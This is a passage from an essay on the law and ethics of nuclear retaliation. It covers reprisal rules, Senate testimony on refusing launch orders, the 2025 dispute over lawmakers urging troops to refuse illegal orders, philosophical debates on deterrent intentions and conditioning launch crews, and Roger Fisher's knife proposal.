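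Whether retaliation would be lawful depends on its target and its purpose. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks on civilians, even as reprisals. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act by which a state tries to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to take measures against an enemy that deliberately attacked its civilians, but solely to make the enemy stop, after the enemy had ignored a warning, and by a decision at the highest level of government. The United States never ratified the protocol, and has argued that banning reprisals removes a deterrent that protects civilians.

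Both countries also say that the protocol's new rules don't apply to nuclear weapons, although Freedman finds nothing in the wording to support this. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal. It couldn't decide whether using them would be legal in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake.

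Even the British reservation wouldn't cover a retaliatory strike that can't make the enemy stop. A submarine commander opening a letter of last resort would also find it hard to warn the enemy without giving away his position. The older rules against attacking civilians would still apply even if the protocol didn't, so a strike on a city purely for revenge would probably be illegal. A strike on the enemy's remaining missiles might be lawful. Since 2013, the United States has required all its nuclear plans to follow the basic principles of the law of armed conflict.

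### Who is supposed to refuse

In November 2017, while President Trump was threatening North Korea, a Senate committee held a hearing on his power to order a nuclear strike. It was the first congressional committee hearing on the subject since 1976, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, testified that a launch order can be refused (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*, 2017).

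In the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he would have disobeyed a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that he considered disproportionate and therefore illegal. Kehler said yes. He admitted that the conversation would be very difficult, but thought there would be time for it in Cardin's scenario.

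The headline is true of generals, but Kehler gave crews a different role. In his written statement, he said that he and other senior leaders had to resolve legal concerns "on behalf of" the men and women in the nuclear forces. He wrote that crew members "must have complete confidence" that others have enforced the highest legal standards, from the choice of targets to the president's command. Under this system, any legal refusal should therefore come from the people near the top, who know the target and can consult a lawyer.

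A few days later, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said something similar at a conference in Halifax, Nova Scotia. He said that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. He added that an officer who carried out an unlawful order could go to prison for life. An attack might leave no time for this discussion, or for the one Kehler described.

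A retaliatory order also has a firmer legal basis than the order Cardin had in mind. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that a president would need approval from Congress to start a war with a country like North Korea, but not to defend the United States against a sudden attack. So a general who would refuse to strike first might have no legal ground for refusing to retaliate.

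In November 2025, the duty to refuse became a partisan dispute. Six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders, without naming any particular order. Trump accused them of seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon opened an investigation of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured him and moved to reduce his retired rank. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury declined to indict the six, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Kelly because it probably violated his freedom of speech.

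The lawmakers had stated the existing law correctly. Their critics objected that a general invitation to refuse, without an example, would make troops doubt lawful orders. The June 2025 survey of troops suggests that such messages might have some effect, since fewer said they would obey an order to bomb a city after thinking about unlawful orders. But the dispute was much more about the use of troops at home and attacks on suspected drug boats than about nuclear weapons, and it did not give a launch crew the facts it would need to recognise an unlawful order.

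### A private veto

Some officers would refuse even a lawful order. The main argument against this is that voters choose the president, not a lieutenant, to decide whether the country will retaliate. If every officer may refuse whenever he disagrees, unelected officers take over the most important decision a government can make.

Refusal could also weaken deterrence. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described an "always-never dilemma" to the Senate committee. Nuclear weapons must always be ready for use when a president properly orders it, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can undermine the other, and a right to refuse would make "always" harder to achieve. Kehler warned that conflicting signals could leave the forces confused or paralysed at a critical moment.

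These are good reasons not to give crews a formal right to refuse on personal grounds, but they don't settle what one person should do. Civilian control exists above all to stop officers from using force without permission, and an officer who declines to turn a key isn't doing that. In the silo force, one officer's refusal would probably not prevent the launch, so it would hardly affect the president's decision or the enemy's calculations. These reasons apply much more strongly to a refusal by the four people on a submarine, or by crews acting together.

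Feaver wanted subordinates to do what they were supposed to do, "no more and no less, but with appropriate judgment". People can reduce risks as well as introduce them. He said it had been technically possible for decades to remove people from the launch process, but that every generation of leaders had understood that this would be foolhardy.

An officer with moral objections would do better to raise them before an order arrives. Kenny thought that peacetime attitudes matter more in nuclear war than in earlier wars, because nobody will have time to form new ones. But American rules recognise conscientious objectors only if they object to war in any form. An officer who would fight in an ordinary war but not a nuclear one must therefore ask for other duties and hope that his superiors agree. Harold Hering asked for other duties and lost his career, although he had only questioned the safeguards.

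The alternative is to say nothing and plan to refuse. Pruss's defence of bluffing doesn't cover this, because he thinks a false promise is wrong even if an empty threat is not, and an officer who signs a statement that he will launch if lawfully ordered has made a promise to his own side. If consequences were all that mattered, the plan might look ideal, since the enemy would still be afraid and the officer would kill nobody.

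### Benefactors and fiends

Lewis asked what to think of the crews if deterrence really required them to intend useless retaliation. They would be "benefactors of us all", because forming that intention would have protected their country in the best way possible. They would also be "fiends in human shape", ready to commit unprecedented massacres for vengeance. He saw no need to combine these into one verdict, since we can admire a man for doing right and also condemn him for being prepared to do wrong.

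But Lewis didn't believe that actual crews were like this. He thought they were decent people who intended to fire only if it would be right, and that it was slander to describe them as the paradox does. If he was mistaken and they intended to launch whether or not it was right, he thought they were a danger to mankind and "we ought to remove them from their posts at once". The counter-claim is that a state needs the kind of crews Lewis would have removed.

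The philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out that a president who is bluffing about retaliation must still leave his subordinates with a real intention to retaliate. If it is wrong to form that intention, McMahan argued, it must also be wrong to implant it in others, so people who oppose deterrence on principle would have to reject bluffing too. Dworkin answered that crews intend only to obey. They give up some autonomy, but so do people in every army and many other organisations.

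This answer is convincing for a crew member who could still refuse, because he has agreed to trust his superiors within limits. It wouldn't work for someone whom a state had altered to fire regardless, because the state would have implanted his readiness to kill and removed the limits.

### What a state may do to its crews

Kavka discussed three people who each need to become morally worse to prevent a disaster. One refuses, and we suspect him of caring more about his own purity than about other people's lives. Another corrupts himself, and we admire his sacrifice but wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails, and Kavka thought we might admire him most. All three were making decisions about their own characters. Nobody would admire an air force for corrupting a lieutenant, because its leaders would be sacrificing his virtue rather than their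 own.

The lieutenant's consent would matter. Officers who accept missile duty know roughly what it involves, and someone who agrees to hours of drill in a simulator has no more complaint than a pilot who practises emergency landings. It is more doubtful that anyone can validly consent to losing their judgement. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. An officer who agreed to become unable to refuse would likewise be unable to change his mind when the order came and he learned what he had agreed to. An officer whom the Air Force had simply assigned to missile duty would have agreed to even less.

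Pruss's maze example suggests when blind obedience is acceptable. The person in the maze chooses for himself to obey, for a short time and to save his own life, and he is morally certain that his guide is good. A launch officer might serve for years under presidents he knows little about, and the people at risk are mostly strangers. He could reasonably train himself to act quickly on a valid order, but the maze example doesn't justify someone else conditioning him so that he can't stop.

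Conditioning would also affect who is to blame. Kavka distinguished deliberately taking a risk of killing someone from taking a risk that one will later kill deliberately. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger takes the first risk, since he may cause a fatal accident. A mild young man who joins a violent gang takes the second, because he may become someone who kills on purpose. An officer who volunteers for conditioning resembles the young man, and would share responsibility for what he later did even if he could no longer help it. If the state conditioned him without his consent, the responsibility would fall on the people who designed the programme and on whoever gave the order. They might be hard to identify, and many of them would be dead in the scenario under dispute.

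Some of the harm would come afterwards as moral injury, the psychologists' term for lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. In 2002 Peter Kilner, an American army officer who taught ethics at West Point, argued in the journal *Military Review* that reflexive training gets soldiers to kill before they have made a moral decision, and leaves them to deal with their consciences later. He wanted to keep the training, but thought commanders who used it owed their soldiers an explanation of why the killing was justified. The missile force's ethics course, whatever its faults, was an attempt to give that explanation, and the Air Force withdrew it.

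Very few people have taken part in a nuclear attack, so there is almost no evidence of how a launch would affect a crew. Paul Tibbets, who piloted the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, said for the rest of his life that he had no regrets. Claude Eatherly, who flew the weather plane ahead of him, became famous for his remorse and spent time in psychiatric hospitals, though a later investigator doubted that Hiroshima was the cause. Both men came home to a country that had won the war and mostly approved of the bombing, but a crew that retaliated for a destroyed country would not have that comfort.

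### Fisher's knife

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed making the decision to launch harder instead of making the operator more obedient. He published the suggestion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981, and *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints it. A young officer accompanies the president with a case containing the nuclear launch codes. Fisher suggested sealing the code in a capsule and implanting it beside the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wanted the president to "realize what death is" before ordering millions of deaths in military jargon.

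Fisher's friends at the Pentagon were appalled. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he might never push the button. Their objection assumes that a president judges better when the victims are abstract, while Fisher thought the opposite. Far fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when they had to touch the learner. This suggests that closeness would change what people do, but it doesn't show whether people judge better up close or at a distance.

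The knife would be a crude test, because it might stop a president from destroying missiles that were about to kill millions of his own people and wouldn't deter one who found killing easy. It would also involve killing an innocent person, though he would have volunteered, unlike the people killed by the missiles.

The knife requirement might weaken deterrence less than the Pentagon officials feared. In the earlier launch-chain example, if the knife halved the president's willingness, the chance of retaliation would fall from 36% to 18%, still enough to deter both the cautious attacker and the optimistic one. But if the officials were right and no president would ever use the knife, a rival who knew about the requirement would have no reason to fear retaliation.

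Wellerstein also found a letter from the mid-1980s in which the physicist Owen Chamberlain made a related proposal. Each superpower's 200 most important political and military figures would send a child, grandchild or other young relative to live in the other country. Chamberlain called it a gimmick and wished for a better word than "hostages". Wellerstein points out that everyone else's children are hostages already. Unlike the knife, this plan would make a leader reluctant to attack first even if the other side were unwilling to retaliate, because his own missiles would endanger his family.
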